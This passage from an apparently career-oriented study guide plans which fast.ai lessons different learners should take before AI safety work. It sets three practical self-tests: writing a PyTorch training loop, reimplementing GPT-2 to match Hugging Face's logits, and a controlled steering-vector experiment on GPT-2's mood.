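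After the rewrite, about 70 hours remain, or three and a half weeks at 20 hours a week. That just fits within the one-month limit but leaves little time for interpretability techniques.

An engineer who mainly wants to test models with prompts can stop much earlier. Lessons 1 to 5 in the selection above take a little over 40 hours. The engineer could then add a published benchmark to inspect-evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. BlueDot Impact suggests this as a first contribution. Evaluation skills are in demand, according to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, and this kind of work depends more on careful programming than on knowledge of gradients.

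**The mathematician** should start with Python, because Howard assumes a year of coding experience. Fifty hours is enough to follow the notebooks, though it won't replace that year. 80,000 Hours recommends the free book *Automate the Boring Stuff with Python*. Nanda and Smith suggest doing the first third of a set of 100 array exercises, preferably with PyTorch tensors.

The mathematician will already know the gradients in lesson 3 and the chain rule in lesson 13, and can go straight to the code. Lesson 11 is worth the full 12 hours because knowing what a matrix product is doesn't help much with fixing a tensor of the wrong shape. Lesson 14 is good practice in organising a longer program. Rogers-Smith advised adding a theoretical course, but the mathematician should wait until an experiment requires one, because unfamiliar code is a much more likely obstacle.

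**Someone who can already write their own training code** has little reason to take Part 1. The hooks in lessons 16 and 17 may be new to them, and lesson 24's explanation of attention is useful before building GPT-2. They can spend the rest of their time on the language model itself. Someone who has only called `fine_tune`, or the equivalent in another library, is better off starting with the pet-classifier rewrite.

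Anyone who finds a lesson easy should skip to its exercises, and skip those too if they are easy. Learners who prefer ARENA's exercises can spend most of the Part 2 hours on them instead, since doing both in full would teach many of the same things twice.

### Three tests for stopping

Employers have published some tests of their own, but these are too hard for deciding how much of the course to do, because a learner can begin small experiments long before passing them. 80,000 Hours quotes a Google DeepMind hiring post that said the safety team would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk to people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library in a few weeks. The three tests below show when more lessons are unlikely to be the best use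 of time.

One test is whether the reader can write a training loop and train a small network on an unfamiliar table of data within two hours, starting from an empty file and using the PyTorch documentation but no AI or old notebooks. The network should beat a simple baseline on validation data and memorise a single small batch when trained on that batch alone.

The next step after a failed attempt depends on what went wrong. Someone who couldn't remember the steps should write the loop from lesson 5 again the next day, without rewatching the lecture. Someone who got errors about tensor shapes should do the broadcasting exercises in lesson 11. If the code ran but the model didn't learn, the learner should be able to find the reason using the checks on inputs, starting loss and activations, and anyone who finds it unaided has more or less passed.

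**Build GPT-2 and match the original.** Write the model in plain PyTorch, load the published parameters and compare the results with Hugging Face's version. Here `mine` is the learner's model, which returns logits:

```
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
ref = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
mine.eval()

text = "The film dragged, but the ending was"
ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
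with torch.no_grad():
    a, b = mine(ids), ref(ids).logits

print((a - b).abs().max())
print((a.argmax(-1) == b.argmax(-1)).all())
```

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest difference between the two models' logits should be well under 0.01. Checking only that they predict the same next token can miss errors. For example, GPT-2 uses an approximate formula for GELU, the function it uses in place of ReLU. A model with the exact formula will usually predict the same tokens, but its logits will be slightly off.

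Loading the parameters is part of the test. Hugging Face stores most of GPT-2's weight matrices transposed relative to PyTorch's linear layers, so the learner has to transpose them back. If the learner forgets, PyTorch reports an error for a 768 by 3,072 matrix, but not for the output matrix of each attention layer, which is 768 by 768 and fits either way round.

Matching the original is also a better check than training a new model and seeing whether it learns. The graduate who had specialised in images first wrote each block of GPT-2 roughly like this:

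```
x = self.ln1(x)
x = x + self.attention(x)
```

The first line replaces the residual stream with its normalised version. GPT-2 normalises only the copy that goes into attention:

```
x = x + self.attention(self.ln1(x))
```

A model with this bug can still learn, but less well, so a beginner could easily blame the learning rate or the small dataset. If the beginner loaded the published parameters instead, the results would differ from the original model's from the first block onwards.

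To find such a bug, the learner can run the reference model with `output_hidden_states=True`, which returns a list of the residual stream's values before every block, and compare these with their own model's. The first difference shows which part to check. The last item in the list is taken after the final normalisation, so it needs a separate comparison. If comparing the models doesn't help, the learner should rebuild that part with an exercise from ARENA or Nanda and Smith's notebook that tests each piece as it is built. Someone who can't explain what the failing part is supposed to do should go back to lesson 24 or a written explanation of attention.

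**Steer a model's mood.** The last test is a common exercise for newcomers to interpretability. An AI model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner runs them all through GPT-2, saves the residual stream at a middle layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average for happy prompts − average for sad prompts

The result is a **steering vector**, a direction in the activations that may correspond to mood. While GPT-2 continues some new, neutral prompts, a hook on the same layer adds the vector to every token's activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

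h′ = h + αv

An AI model then rates how happy each continuation sounds, without being told which ones the learner steered. The steered continuations should get higher ratings than the others. The exercise is short, but it requires hooks, text generation and grading, which are parts of a safety experiment that the other two tests leave out.

It should include a control, because adding anything to the activations changes the text. A random vector of the same length works well. Suppose the learner collects 50 continuations of each kind and the model rates them from 1 to 10:

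| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No steering | 5.1 |
| Random vector | 5.2 |
| Steering vector | 6.4 |

If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the mean ratings for the steering and random vectors has a standard error of 0.4. The gap of 1.2 then has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The learner still has to read some of the continuations, because with a large α GPT-2 may just repeat cheerful words and the grader may rate that highly. It is best to choose α on one set of prompts and report the result on another.

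If the ratings don't move, the learner should first try an extremely large α. If the text stays normal even then, the hook isn't changing anything, and the learner should go back to the landmark experiment and its two controls. If the text turns to nonsense at a large α but its mood never changes at a smaller one, the problem may be the vector. Perhaps the happy prompts are longer than the sad ones, or the layer is too late to have much effect. It is worth spending an afternoon trying other layers and better-matched prompts. A well-run attempt that finds no effect on such a small model should still count as a pass if the learner can show that the hook and the grader work.

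A learner who fails the same test twice for the same reason probably needs help from a person more than another lecture. The engineer with the grant paid for tutors in mathematics and machine learning and found that they sped up the work considerably. The iOS developer learned most from patient partners in Oxford. A study partner from fast.ai's forum is free and may be enough to identify the problem.
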